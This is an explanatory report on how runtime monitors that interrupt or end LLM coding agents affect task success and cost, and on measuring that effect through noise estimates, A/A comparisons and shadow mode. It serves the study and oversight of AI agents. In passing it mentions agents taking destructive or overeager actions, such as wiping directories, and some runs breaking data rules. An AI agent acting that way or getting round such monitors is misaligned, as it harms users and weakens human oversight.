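# Do runtime monitors that stop LLM agents early lower task success? How to test it and what the tests have found

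## How monitors stop agents, and how the effect on success is counted

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model carries out a task by taking an action, such as running a command, editing a file or searching the web, and then using the result to choose the next action. A runtime monitor is separate software that reads the agent's actions and their results during a run and can interrupt or end it. People install monitors to prevent damage and to save money, since agents often keep going long after a run has gone wrong. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of command-line coding agents, found that only 18% of failed runs ended soon after the agent's error had become unrecoverable. *AgentStop* (Pham, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2026) measured the energy that a coding agent used on a laptop. Four in five runs failed, and failed runs used about 3,000 milliwatt-hours on average,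 while successful runs used about half that.

A monitor has to act before anyone knows how the run would have ended. Some of the runs it stops would have succeeded, but nobody sees those lost successes. Published estimates of the loss also come in different forms that are easy to confuse, so it helps to clarify first how the loss is counted.

### One run, and where the monitor sits in it

Success is counted per agent run, which many papers call a trajectory. A run is one attempt by one agent at one task, from the first step to the scored end. *Wink* (2026), which presents a system for correcting coding agents while they work, describes a run as a loop that starts with a user message stating the task. The model writes its reasoning and a tool call, the tool runs, and its output is added to the record. The model then takes the whole record as input and writes more reasoning and another call.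 This repeats until the model marks the task complete or the run meets some other termination condition, and the agent submits a diff, the set of changes it made to the code. On SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 real GitHub issues used in several of the studies below, hidden tests then check whether the diff solves the issue, and the run is scored as a pass or a fail.

Even an "unmonitored" run has limits. In *StopLoss*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran their agents with a cap of 100 turns, a two-hour timeout and a spending cap. In the hacking exercise that *Assuring Agent Safety Evaluations By Analysing Transcripts* describes, an attempt ended when the agent submitted the correct answer, overran its context window (the amount of text the model can read at once) or had used 2.5 million tokens. The unit of a limit also affects how early it ends a run. Inspect, the evaluation software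 of the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), can limit turns or messages. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.util* defines a turn as one call to the model, whereas a message limit also counts the user's messages and the tools' output. A cap of 30 messages can therefore end a run after roughly half as many actions as a cap of 30 turns.

The monitor attaches to this loop from outside. *Algorithmic Circuit Breakers* (Ugbomeh, 2026) proposes a monitor that checks every tool call before it runs, checks the output afterwards, and returns one of three decisions (allow, pause or halt) that the surrounding software must carry out. Other monitors check less often. The *StopLoss* monitor checks at tool steps 5, 8, 11 and so on, and reads only the three most recent actions and their outputs. *AgentStop* checks once, after a step fixed in advance.

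### What makes a monitor trip

A monitor trips when its condition is met, whether or not anything then happens to the run. The simplest conditions are limits on steps, tokens, time or cost. Ugbomeh's sample code allows 120 seconds, 25 tool calls and 50,000 tokens. Such limits are crude because steps vary in cost. Tianpan.co's *Agent Circuit Breakers* points out that a step that sends 200,000 tokens of context to a reasoning model can cost hundreds of times as much as a short prompt to a small model. It also recommends monitoring the rate of spending, so that the monitor trips when an agent that normally costs ten cents per request starts spending five dollars a minute.

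A loop detector keeps a short list of recent tool calls, ignores cosmetic differences in their arguments (such as extra spaces or a different order of keys), and triggers when the same call keeps recurring. One example threshold, from tianpan.co, is five identical calls in the last seven steps. The detector should also compare results, because a repeated call that returns something new each time may be ordinary progress, as when an agent waits for a build to finish.

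Learned failure predictors estimate from the run so far whether it will fail, and trip when the estimate passes a threshold. They differ mainly in their inputs. *AgentStop* uses the probabilities that the model assigned to its own output tokens, along with the length of each step and how much it repeats the previous one. *StopLoss* and the monitor trained in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) use visible text, so both also work with commercial models whose internals are closed. The predictor in *Doomed from the Start* (2026) uses the model's internal activations. The policy in *BAGEN* (2026) uses the agent's own estimate at every turn and stops the run when that estimate is "impossible". Such predictors may learn only to recognise hard tasks. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) examines how well they predict failure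 when the comparison is limited to successful and failed runs of the same model on the same task. A predictor that only recognises hard tasks may still save money, but when it trips there is little reason to expect a second attempt to go better.

Other monitors check an agent's actions for rule violations or signs of danger. Ugbomeh's code halts a run if the agent calls a tool that is not on the permitted list, or if the call's arguments contain what looks like a secret key. It also adds up weaker signals, such as the number of write operations and of suspicious phrases in retrieved text, into a risk score, pausing the run at 0.6 and halting it at 0.8. Some checks use a model. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes a classifier that reviews each of the coding agent's tool calls before it runs, looking for destructive actions such as mass deletion of files. These checks don't predict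 whether the task will fail, so they may be triggered when the agent is one step from passing every test.

### What happens after the trip

The most drastic response is a kill, which ends the run with no retry or handover. A kill is easily confused with stopping the agent and scoring whatever it has produced, which Inspect does at a message limit. UK AISI's *Setting Limits* adds that the score will presumably be "incorrect". In *AgentStop*, the question-answering agents had ten steps, then an eleventh in which they had to answer with what they had. Forced answers are sometimes right, so an evaluation that uses them will show a smaller loss from the same step limit than one that marks unfinished runs as failures.

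Some stops only pause the run. According to Lens' *Spending limits*, the documentation for a commercial agent-hosting product, an agent that reaches its spending cap loses access to the model but keeps its process and disk, and resumes if someone raises the cap. Whether such a run counts as a failure depends on when it is scored.

The remaining responses try to save the task. The system can restart the agent from scratch or with part of its earlier work. It can also freeze the run and pass it to a stronger model or a person, which tianpan.co prefers to termination because it preserves the partial work. Handing over to a person is a weaker safeguard if that person only clicks through requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users reject only 3% of individual permission requests, compared with 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval. Finally,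 the monitor can warn the agent or undo its last step, then let it continue. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) tested these two responses. A warning changes what the agent does next, which can save a failing run or derail a good one. For loops, tianpan.co suggests warning the agent first, allowing one more step, and ending the run only if the loop persists.

### The accounting of a kill

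Suppose that an unfinished run counts as a failure, and that the monitor changes nothing before it trips. Then each run belongs to one of three groups. If the monitor never trips, the run ends as it would have ended anyway. If it trips on a run that was going to fail, the run still fails, only sooner and more cheaply. If it trips on a run that would have succeeded, which is a false trip, a success becomes a failure. Only false trips move the success rate:

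$$\text{success rate with kills} = \text{success rate without} - \frac{\text{false trips}}{\text{all runs}}$$

This equation does not include the number of failures the monitor catches. A monitor that catches every failing run and one that catches none lower success by the same amount if they make the same number of false trips. It also follows that a kill can never raise the success rate. If a live test of a pure kill shows a gain, either chance produced it or one of the two suppositions is false. The second supposition is worth checking in practice, because a slow monitor uses up part of the agent's time limit, and a monitor that makes the agent estimate its own chance of success may add text to the context the agent then works from.

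The loss in task success can be reported as a share of all runs or as a share of the runs that would have succeeded. Pham and colleagues define their "task utility drop" as the share of would-be successes that the monitor stops, and report savings at a drop of less than 5%. Their coding agent solved 94 of 500 tasks, so a 5% drop is fewer than five runs, or under one percentage point of success. The main agent in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* solves 66.6% of its tasks, so a 5% drop there would be 3.3 points. *BAGEN* reports a loss of 1.6 to 4.2 points of overall success, depending on the model. Token savings also have different denominators. *BAGEN* reports saving 28% to 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs, whereas Wang and colleagues report saving 14.6% to 20.4% of all tokens.

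The rule that a stop can only lower success has two exceptions. The first is when the work already passes at the moment of the stop and later steps would have broken it. Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026), in *Termination Lag*, saved the agent's patch after every step and ran the hidden tests on each version afterwards, so the agent never saw the results. Of the runs that reached a correct patch, 1% to 8% ended with an incorrect one, depending on the model and the benchmark. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Coherence Collapse*, found five runs in which the agent produced a patch identical to the official fix and later destroyed it. When they submitted the intermediate versions instead, all five passed.

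Stopping a run early and submitting its current patch can raise success only slightly. The figures in *Termination Lag* imply that stopping every run at its first correct patch would raise Laguna-XS.2's success rate from 48% to about 52% on a multilingual version of SWE-bench, and Qwen3-Coder's from 43.8% to a little over 44% on SWE-bench Verified. Reaching these upper limits would require a monitor with access to the hidden tests. A real monitor could also stop a run while a previously correct patch is broken. In 31% of the Laguna runs that reached a correct patch on the multilingual set, the agent broke the patch and then repaired it. Stopping very early will usually leave no patch to submit, since the study's two main models made their first edit to the source code at a median step of 30 to 45.

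The other way out is to spend the saved budget on the task again.

### A thousand runs

Suppose 600 of 1,000 runs would succeed without a monitor. The monitor stops 150 runs, including 30 that would have succeeded. That leaves 570 successes, so the success rate falls from 60% to 57%. It falls even though 80% of the stopped runs would have failed anyway and the monitor stops only 5% of the runs that would have succeeded.

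Now suppose that the system restarts each of the 150 tasks and that 36 of the restarts succeed.

| | Runs | Solved without the monitor | Solved after kills | Solved after restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor does not trip | 850 | 570 | 570 | 570 |
| Monitor trips | 150 | 30 | 0 | 36 |
| All | 1,000 | 600 | 570 | 606 |

The success rate is now 60.6%. The restarts had to solve 30 of the 150 tasks to break even, or 20%, which equals the share of trips that were false. These could be the 30 tasks lost to false trips or any other 30.

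The gain of 0.6 points is a fair measure of the monitor's effect only if the unmonitored agent gets the same total compute. Suppose the average run uses one unit of compute, the kills save 100 units and the restarts use 200. The monitored system then uses 1,100 units instead of 1,000, and its six additional solved tasks take about 17 extra units each, ten times the average per solved task without the monitor. A fair test gives the unmonitored agent 1,100 units too, perhaps as a higher step limit, or as second attempts on some tasks with a rule for choosing between the two answers. If that raises its success rate to 61%, the monitor has lowered success for the same compute.

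Wang and colleagues ran an agent five times on each of 100 tasks, and 333 of the 500 runs succeeded without intervention. The run counts here are calculated from their published percentages. At its loosest setting, the monitor triggered on 194 runs, 80 of which would have succeeded. Stopping those 194 runs for good would have cut success from 66.6% to 50.6%. Restarting them from scratch lost 22 of the 80 successes and rescued 23 of the 114 failures, which raised success by one run, to 66.8%, and used 18.2% more tokens than the agent without a monitor. A third variant let the restarted agent inspect the stopped agent's edits and apply them if it chose. It lost 7 successes and rescued 33 failures, raising success to 71.8% with 43.8% more tokens.

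The last result improves on restarting blind, though part of the difference may come from the additional compute. It is less clear whether it beats an unmonitored agent, because Wang and colleagues compared it with one on its ordinary budget. They left out methods that sample several full attempts, which would be the most natural way for an unmonitored agent to use a 43.8% larger budget.

### Four yardsticks

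Success per task is the yardstick used so far, and it suits someone with a fixed list of tasks who wants as many of them solved as possible. It takes no account of money. Liang and colleagues use cost per solved task instead, dividing everything spent, monitoring included, by the number of successes that survive. Let $g$ be the share of the execution cost that the kills avoid, $m$ the monitor's own cost as a share of the original execution cost, and $r$ the share of would-be successes that the monitor kills. Total spending is then multiplied by $1-g+m$ and the number of solved tasks by $1-r$, so

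$$\frac{\text{cost per solved task with the monitor}}{\text{cost per solved task without}} = \frac{1-g+m}{1-r}$$

The ratio is below one only when $g > m + r$, which means the share of the cost saved by the kills must exceed the share the monitor uses plus the share of successes lost.

Liang and colleagues applied this to complete recorded runs, cutting each one off where the monitor would have stopped it. They compared their own small monitor with general-purpose models that were given the same excerpts and used to predict whether the run would fail. SWE-bench Pro, listed beside Verified in the table, is a harder benchmark of the same type, and its runs cost more.

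| Monitor | Benchmark and agent | Success without | Success with kills | Change in cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StopLoss | Verified, GPT-5.6 Luna | 72.0% | 71.3% | −4.5% |
| StopLoss | Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna | 67.6% | 48.8% | −24.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 as judge | Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.7% | 73.4% | +34.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 as judge | Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.2% | 47.9% | −26.5% |

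In the second row, the monitor cuts the cost per solved task by nearly a quarter but lowers the success rate by almost 19 points. It stopped 40 of the 144 runs that would have succeeded, and only 30 runs that would have failed. Cost per solved task still improved because total spending fell to about 55% of the original, while the number of solved tasks fell only to 72%.

The right reading depends on how much a solved task is worth. In that row, the monitor saves about 1.6 times the ordinary cost of a solved task for each of the 40 successes lost. Anyone who values a solution at more than that should prefer no monitor, and most people who want a bug fixed value the fix at far more than the price of the compute. The monitor makes sense when tasks are plentiful and interchangeable, for instance when the runs only produce training data.

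The third measure, success at equal spend, also depends on whether the list of tasks is fixed. If the savings go to fresh tasks of similar difficulty, the original budget yields about 190 solved tasks instead of 144. If the list is fixed, the savings can only go to retries, which would have to solve 40 of the 70 stopped tasks to get back to 144.

The Opus rows show that an accurate monitor can still raise costs. On Verified, this judge separated failing from succeeding runs better than any other monitor in the study. Stopping runs early avoided 16.0% of the execution cost, but the judge's own calls cost 44.9% of the original budget, so the cost per solved task rose by a third. On Pro, where runs cost more, the same model used in the same way saved enough to cover its calls. Pham and colleagues found a related problem when measuring wasted energy. When a monitor stops a run that would have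 succeeded, the energy already used on that run counts as wasted, so a monitor that stops runs too readily can increase wasted energy overall.

Harm avoided is the hardest of the four to compare with the others, because ordinary benchmark scores don't measure harm. A run that fixes the issue but also wipes an unrelated directory can still pass the tests, so stopping it counts as a false trip. Measuring this benefit takes separate data on harmful actions, usually reported as rates per action. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports Anthropic's own finding that its action classifier wrongly flags 0.4% of actions in real traffic and misses 17% of real overeager actions. If each action in a run of 50 carried an independent 0.4% chance of a wrong flag, 18% of harmless runs would have at least one. The true share is probably lower, because flags probably cluster in certain runs.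 Even so, at that rate it matters a lot whether a flag blocks one action or ends the whole run.

A team that wants to weigh harm against success has to assign a value to each. In the example of the thousand runs, stopping runs early reduced the number of solved tasks by 30. If one of the 150 stopped runs would have deleted a production database, most teams would accept that loss, but the success rate would still be 57% because it doesn't count prevented harm.

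## Measuring how much results vary without any monitor

The accounting so far treated every run as having one natural end, which the monitor either leaves alone or cuts off. That works for a run already recorded to its end, but an agent that solves a task once may fail it the next time with the same model, prompt and tools. If a team runs its tasks once without a monitor and once with one, some outcomes will change even if the monitor never stops a run. The team has to know how many such changes to expect before it attributes any of them to the monitor.

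### Why two runs of the same agent differ

A language model gives every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a probability, and the software around it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, illustrate this with a customer-support agent and invented numbers. The agent has a 64% chance of looking up the order, a 20% chance of escalating the case and a 14% chance of asking for clarification. More than a third of runs therefore start with something other than the lookup and continue from a different result. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the choice favours the most likely token. Halving it in this example raises the lookup's probability to 87%. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely token, so the choice itself is no longer random.

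Runs still differ at temperature 0 because computers round the numbers they add, so the order of addition can change the total. For example, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ comes out as 0, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ comes out as 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of the variation in hosted models to how busy the server is. The server processes many users' requests together in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. An identical batch gives an identical answer, but nobody outside the company controls which batch a request joins. The resulting differences are tiny and matter only when two tokens are almost equally likely, but a long agent run has many chances for that to happen.

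Other variation comes from outside the model. Web pages and databases change, and a slow server can push a run past its time limit even if the model writes the same text as before.

A fixed seed, the number that starts the random generator, controls only the random draws. OpenAI's *reproducible outputs with the seed parameter* says outputs will "mostly be identical" when the seed, the settings and the server configuration all match, and that the configuration may change a few times a year. Microsoft's *reproducible output* says longer outputs are generally less repeatable even with a seed, which is a problem for agents. A seed also can't keep a web page from changing. Even if a seed made runs fully repeatable, it would reproduce only one of the many ways the run could have gone. If the monitor added even one sentence to the agent's context, the model would compute different probabilities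 from that point on, and the same random draws could pick different tokens.

Results vary between repeated runs much more on some systems than on others, so a noise figure from one agent is of little use for another. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, reran benchmark items at temperature 0 on three hosted set-ups and found them nearly deterministic, with only 0.7% to 2.7% of items changing outcome. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning caused 11 to 58 times as much variation, which is a concern when testing a monitor that sends messages to the agent. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026) put the same queries to 14 models twice, and 5.4% of the results flipped between right and wrong. Gemini 3.7 Flash had no flips, while DeepSeek V4 Flash flipped on 32 queries, or about 11%.

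### How large the variation is

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports the largest measurement for coding agents. It tested three open-weight models with each of two scaffolds (programs that run the agent's loop and give it tools), running each combination at its recommended temperature and at temperature 0. Each of these twelve set-ups attempted all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified ten times, for 60,000 agent runs in total. The paper calls one attempt at the whole benchmark a "run", but this report calls it a "pass" and uses "run" for an agent's attempt at one task. The figures below give the mean success rate over ten passes, followed by ± the standard deviation between passes in percentage points.

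| Model and scaffold | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 16.4% ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9% ± 1.4 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4% ± 1.5 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 63.8% ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 34.9% ± 1.5 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

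The best and worst of the ten passes differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the set-up. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, two single passes of the same agent will differ by more than 2 points about a third of the time and by more than 3 points about one time in six.

Setting the temperature to 0 did not lower the standard deviation in any of the six set-ups, compared with the recommended temperature. The standard deviation rose in four, though ten passes are too few to be sure that those increases are real. The paper's abstract says it was above 1.5 points at temperature 0, but that is true of only three set-ups. For DeepSWE-preview, temperature 0 also cut the success rate by 11 to 15 points. Switching to temperature 0 to reduce noise may therefore make the agent worse without making the results less noisy.

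The runs diverged almost immediately. For DeepSWE-preview on nano-agent, the first differing token appeared at a median position of 5 at the recommended temperature and 56 at temperature 0. In one pair of temperature-0 runs on a Django task, Qwen3-32B wrote the same 93 tokens of reasoning, then continued with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. The first run searched a single file and later inserted its new method in the wrong place, which broke the syntax. The second searched the whole directory, found the right place and solved the task.

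Bjarnason and Monperrus's team also calculated how many passes it takes to detect a difference between two agents:

$$n \ge 2\left(\frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

Here $n$ is the number of passes per agent, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between passes, and $\Delta$ is the true difference in success. The two $z$ values add up to 2.8 for the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With $\sigma$ at 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point difference takes 9 passes per agent, and a 1-point difference takes 36. Each pass covers 500 tasks, so that is 4,500 and 18,000 agent runs per arm. Detecting a 1-point difference would take 8 passes at the lowest standard deviation in the study and 51 at the highest.

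Several effects from the previous section are smaller than that. The *StopLoss* monitor lowered success on SWE-bench Verified by 0.7 points, and a live test would need about 70 passes per arm to detect such a loss at the same noise level. Liang and colleagues could still report it because they cut recorded runs short instead of rerunning them. Restarts can't be tested that way because the new attempt has to be run, and the one-run gain that Wang and colleagues found for blind restarts is well within the noise.

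A benchmark average doesn't show how much results on a single task vary between runs. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) gave coding agents the single task of improving a program that predicts flight delays, and scored the result on a million flights the agents never saw. They ran six pairings of an agent with a model 52 times each. The score is the chance that the program ranks a delayed flight above a punctual one, and the starting code scored 0.715. Among runs that kept to the rules, the median standard deviation within a pairing was 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst pairings' averages. When two agents on the same model were compared using three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Based on the largest gaps observed on two of the models, telling two agents on the same model apart would have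 taken between 39 and 113 runs of each.

Re-running a delivered program reproduced its score to within about 0.0002, so nearly all of this spread arose while the agent worked, not during scoring. The seed could not have reduced the spread, because in this experiment it was only a label that no code read.

Renor (2026), in *One Run Is Not Enough*, tested whether a coding agent built on Gemma 4 31B solves more tasks if the software reminds it of its last finding after trimming its context. As a check, he also ran the agent without the reminder twice on the same 48 tasks, which is called an A/A comparison because it compares a system with itself. The first run solved 25 tasks and the second solved 28. Six tasks went from failure to success and three from success to failure, so the success rate rose by 6.3 percentage points even though the agent had not changed.

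On those 48 tasks, the agent solved 29 with the reminder and 25 without it, a gain of 8.3 points. The outcome differed on only six tasks, five of which were solved only with the reminder. Renor then added 50 new tasks, on which the reminder lowered success by 10 points, with one task solved only with it and six only without it. Over all 98 tasks, the agent solved 47 with the reminder and 48 without it. The plain agent had also solved, on a second attempt, all five of the tasks that were first solved only with the reminder.

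This outcome was unsurprising given the size of the noise. If 18.75% of tasks flip between success and failure, the standard error of the difference over 48 pairs is $\sqrt{0.1875/48}$, or about 6.3 points. The smallest effect the test could detect with 80% power is 2.8 times that, or about 18 points. With 98 pairs it is 12 points, and very few monitors change the success rate by that much.

### What a monitor that does nothing appears to do

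People often describe a monitor's effect with two rates. The disruption rate is the share of baseline successes that fail under the monitor, and the recovery rate is the share of baseline failures that succeed under it. Both rates are well above zero even for a monitor that does nothing.

Let $q$ be the agent's probability of solving a particular task, and suppose that two runs on the task are independent. The first run succeeds and the second fails with probability $q(1-q)$. The reverse has the same probability. Averaged over all tasks, a share $E[q(1-q)]$ of them is expected to go from success to failure, and an equal share from failure to success. Now call the first run "baseline" and the second "with monitor". The baseline solves a share $E[q]$ of the tasks, so

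$$\text{apparent disruption rate} = \frac{E[q(1-q)]}{E[q]}, \qquad \text{apparent recovery rate} = \frac{E[q(1-q)]}{1-E[q]}$$

Suppose the agent has a 90% chance of solving each task in one half of the set and a 30% chance in the other half, so its overall success rate is 60%. If we run each of 1,000 tasks once without the monitor and once with it idle, we expect these counts:

| | Tasks | Baseline successes | of which fail the second time | Baseline failures | of which succeed the second time |
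|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $q = 0.9$ | 500 | 450 | 45 | 50 | 45 |
| $q = 0.3$ | 500 | 150 | 105 | 350 | 105 |
| All | 1,000 | 600 | 150 | 400 | 150 |

The success rate is 60% both times, but the monitor seems to disrupt 150 of 600 successes (25%) and recover 150 of 400 failures (37.5%).

The recovery rate is higher here only because there are fewer failures than successes to divide by. Any idle monitor will seem to recover failures at a higher rate than it disrupts successes if the agent solves more than half its tasks, and the reverse is true below half. Neither rate means much without subtracting the rate an idle monitor would show, and this also applies to published live tests like *The Intervention Paradox*. The difference between the two counts, here 150 minus 150, doesn't need this correction, although it is also noisy.

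The same arithmetic biases tests that use tasks chosen by an earlier result. If a team tests its monitor only on tasks that the agent failed last week, the agent in the example would now solve 37.5% of them even without the monitor. A regression set made of tasks that the agent once solved has the opposite bias, and a monitor that does nothing would appear to cause failures on a quarter of them.

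Published standard deviations allow a rough estimate for real agents. If runs are independent, the variance of the success rate between passes over $N$ tasks is $E[q(1-q)]/N$, where $q$ is the agent's chance of solving a given task. Devstral-2 on nano-agent had a standard deviation of 1.1 points over 500 tasks, so $E[q(1-q)]$ is about 0.06. With a success rate of 63.5%, a monitor that never intervenes would seem to disrupt about 10% of the agent's successes and recover 17% of its failures. For DeepSWE-preview on R2E-Gym, which solved 34.4%, the same calculation gives 33% and 17%. A standard deviation estimated from ten passes is imprecise, so these percentages could easily be off by a third. In Renor's A/A comparison, which allows a direct count, the second pass failed 3 of the first pass's 25 successes (12%) and solved 6 of its 23 failures (26%).

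### Running an A/A comparison

The runs without a monitor should use the same tasks as the real test of the monitor, after a check that each task can be solved. Renor began with 129 public tasks and found that only 37 passed their own tests when he applied the official fix. Installing missing test dependencies raised this to 68, and correcting library versions raised it to 105. A task with a broken test fails in every run, which makes the agent look more consistent than it is. Researchers should remove such tasks under a written rule before any agent results come in. They should keep all the others, including those the agent always or never solves, because removing those would raise the apparent flip rate.

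Two passes are enough to count flips, but *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* points out that a temporary problem at the provider during one pass would look the same as ordinary flipping. *Exact on Paper* (2026), which tests shortcuts in the software that serves language models, found a related problem. It restarted one unchanged server three times, and the answers from any two restarts differed on between 0.74% and 1.83% of items. When the two most similar restarts served as the reference, the automatic check failed the third, although nothing had changed. The paper recommends at least three restarts. For the 60% agent above, running 100 tasks twice each would estimate the true $E[q(1-q)]$ of 15% to within about 4.5 points either way, and running them five times each would estimate it to within about 2.5. Three passes are a reasonable minimum, and five are better if the budget allows.

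The passes should be interleaved in time on the same servers, because a provider can change a hosted model's build or routing without notice. A team that runs the passes a week apart will count that change as noise. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka had every machine run every pairing, and in their comparison of two models they checked that the first and second halves of the larger model's runs had the same average. Renor's plain agent leaked raw reasoning text into its output in 5 of 32 runs on one hosting service and in none of 16 on another, so a change of host between passes could look like an effect of the monitor.

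A team can also check that the monitor's code does nothing when switched off. Renor compared the requests his plain agent sent to the model before and after he added the memory feature. All 33 were identical once he masked random identifiers. The check costs little and can find a stray line in the prompt before the team pays for hundreds of runs.

The record of each run should include the task, pass number, start time, model version, host, settings, outcome, and the steps, tokens and money used. It should also include why the run ended, because a timeout or context overflow indicates a different problem from a wrong answer. The full transcript and final patch should be kept too. Re-scoring some patches will reveal any tests that give different results on the same code. If an AI judge does the scoring, its inconsistency also needs measuring. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for voice agents,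 had its judge score each trial three times for this reason. The record should also flag runs that broke the rules. In the flight-delay experiment, 10 of 312 runs broke the data rules, and including them raised the median standard deviation from 0.0107 to 0.0133.

The last step is to separate variation within tasks from variation between them. If the agent solves task $i$ in $c_i$ of $m$ runs, then

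$$\text{within-task variance} = \text{average over tasks of } \frac{c_i\,(m-c_i)}{m\,(m-1)}$$

This estimates $E[q(1-q)]$. The more obvious formula, $\frac{c_i}{m}\left(1-\frac{c_i}{m}\right)$, is too low when $m$ is small, and gives only half the right value with two runs per task. With two runs, the correct estimate is half the share of tasks that flipped, which gives 9.4% in Renor's case.

For pass/fail outcomes with an overall success rate $p$, the total variance is $p(1-p)$, and whatever the within-task part leaves over is variation between tasks. In the 60% example the total is 0.24, of which 0.15 lies within tasks and 0.09 between them. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) recommends reporting the between-task share of the total, known as the intraclass correlation or ICC, which is 0.375 here. The ICC leads straight back to the idle monitor:

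$$\text{apparent disruption rate} = (1-\text{ICC})(1-p), \qquad \text{apparent recovery rate} = (1-\text{ICC})\,p$$

In *EVA-Bench*, differences between scenarios explained only 27% to 31% of the variance in task completion (the intraclass correlation, or ICC). If an agent with that ICC and a 60% pass rate repeated the same tasks with a monitor that never intervened, it would be expected to fail 28% to 29% of the tasks it had passed without one, and the monitor would appear to have caused those failures.

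When both arms attempt the same tasks, differences in difficulty between tasks cancel out, and the remaining noise comes from variation between runs of the same task. More repeats per task reduce that noise, but they don't show whether the result would hold on other tasks. A team that wants to generalise should therefore use some of its runs on additional tasks. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) uses the ICC differently, to measure how far several agent configurations differ on one task. Pooling raw scores from several tasks inflates that figure, because the calculation then counts differences between tasks as differences between configurations.

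An A/A comparison measures how much the unmonitored agent's results vary between runs, but a monitor may change that variation. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) ran each baseline three times and most of its modified agents only once, assuming the modifications didn't affect the variation, and then repeated nine of the modified set-ups to check. That assumption is less safe for monitors. If a monitor stops every run on a task the agent used to solve half the time, the task always fails and its results no longer vary. A warning partway through a run can instead make the agent unreliable on a task it used to solve reliably. Finding out whether the variation has changed requires repeating some tasks in the monitored arm too.

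## Letting flagged runs continue to see what would have happened

A team whose monitor does nothing but stop runs can avoid most of this expensive repetition, because a single run can show the result both with and without the monitor. The team uses what engineers call shadow mode, in which the monitor records when it would have stopped a run but lets the run continue. The record then contains both the stopping point and the run's actual outcome.

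### The procedure

1. Freeze the monitor, including its code, prompt, model version and threshold. Choose the threshold on other tasks and expect it to behave differently on new ones. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, tuned monitors for simulated robots to trip on 5% of successful runs. On new runs, one monitor tripped on about 7% of the successes and another on 26.5%.
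2. Attach the monitor as in live use, with the same checks at the same steps, and switch off only its response.
3. At each trip, log the step, the reason, and the time, tokens and money used so far. Save the agent's work at that point too.
4. Let every run continue to its natural end under the agent's ordinary limits.
5. Score all the runs in the same way. If a person or an AI judge does the scoring, hide which runs tripped.
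6. Count the tripped runs that succeeded and divide by the number of all runs. The result is the success that kills would have cost. Then add up what the tripped runs spent after their first trip, and subtract the monitor's own cost up to that point in every run.

Suppose a team lets flagged runs continue in a test of 500 tasks, with one run each, and the agent solves 300. The monitor flags 60 runs, 15 of which still succeed. Stopping those 60 runs when they were first flagged would have left 285 successes, lowering the success rate from 60% to 57%. If the 500 runs cost $500, including $70 spent on flagged runs after their first flag, and the monitor cost another $10, stopping them would have saved a net $60, or 12%.

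Only the first trip in a run counts, because a kill would have ended the run there. Later trips are still worth logging in case the team wants to know what would happen if the monitor had to trip twice before stopping a run.

A team that uses complete logs to work out when a monitor would have flagged each run must hide the later steps from the monitor. In the robot study, all 262 failed runs lasted until the limit of 220 steps, so the length of a finished run perfectly separated failures from successes. That length is not available to a monitor at step 50 of a live run.

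### Why one run per task is enough

The killed run and the completed run are identical until the monitor trips, including their tokens, tool results and mistakes. After that, the killed run counts as a failure, whatever the agent would have done next. The team can therefore determine the result of the kill without running the task again, which keeps random differences between attempts out of the comparison.

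The saving is large. The agent in the previous section with a 60% success rate gave different results on 30% of tasks when it ran each task twice. Statisticians call such tasks discordant pairs. With 500 tasks and a monitor that makes false trips on 3% of all runs, the standard errors of the measured loss are

$$\text{shadow mode: } \sqrt{\frac{0.03 \times 0.97}{500}} \approx 0.8 \text{ points} \qquad \text{two separate runs: } \sqrt{\frac{0.30}{500}} \approx 2.4 \text{ points}$$

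In shadow mode, the 95% interval around a 3-point loss extends from about 1.8 to 4.9 points. With separate runs, it extends from a gain of 1.8 points to a loss of 7.8, so the team can't tell whether the monitor does any harm. Matching shadow mode's precision with separate runs would take about 5,100 tasks, roughly ten times as many. Each task would also need two runs, making the total number of runs about twenty times as high. Shadow mode's advantage shrinks as false trips become more common.

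The remaining uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks and from chance variation in the agent's runs. If the team runs each task several times, false trips will probably cluster on certain tasks, and treating every run as independent makes the result look too precise. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues used 481 variants of only ten basic robot tasks. They estimated that one monitor added 0.08 resets per completed task, with a 95% interval of 0.03 to 0.14. When they resampled whole basic tasks instead of single runs, the upper end rose to 0.28.

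### Replaying many rules over the same runs

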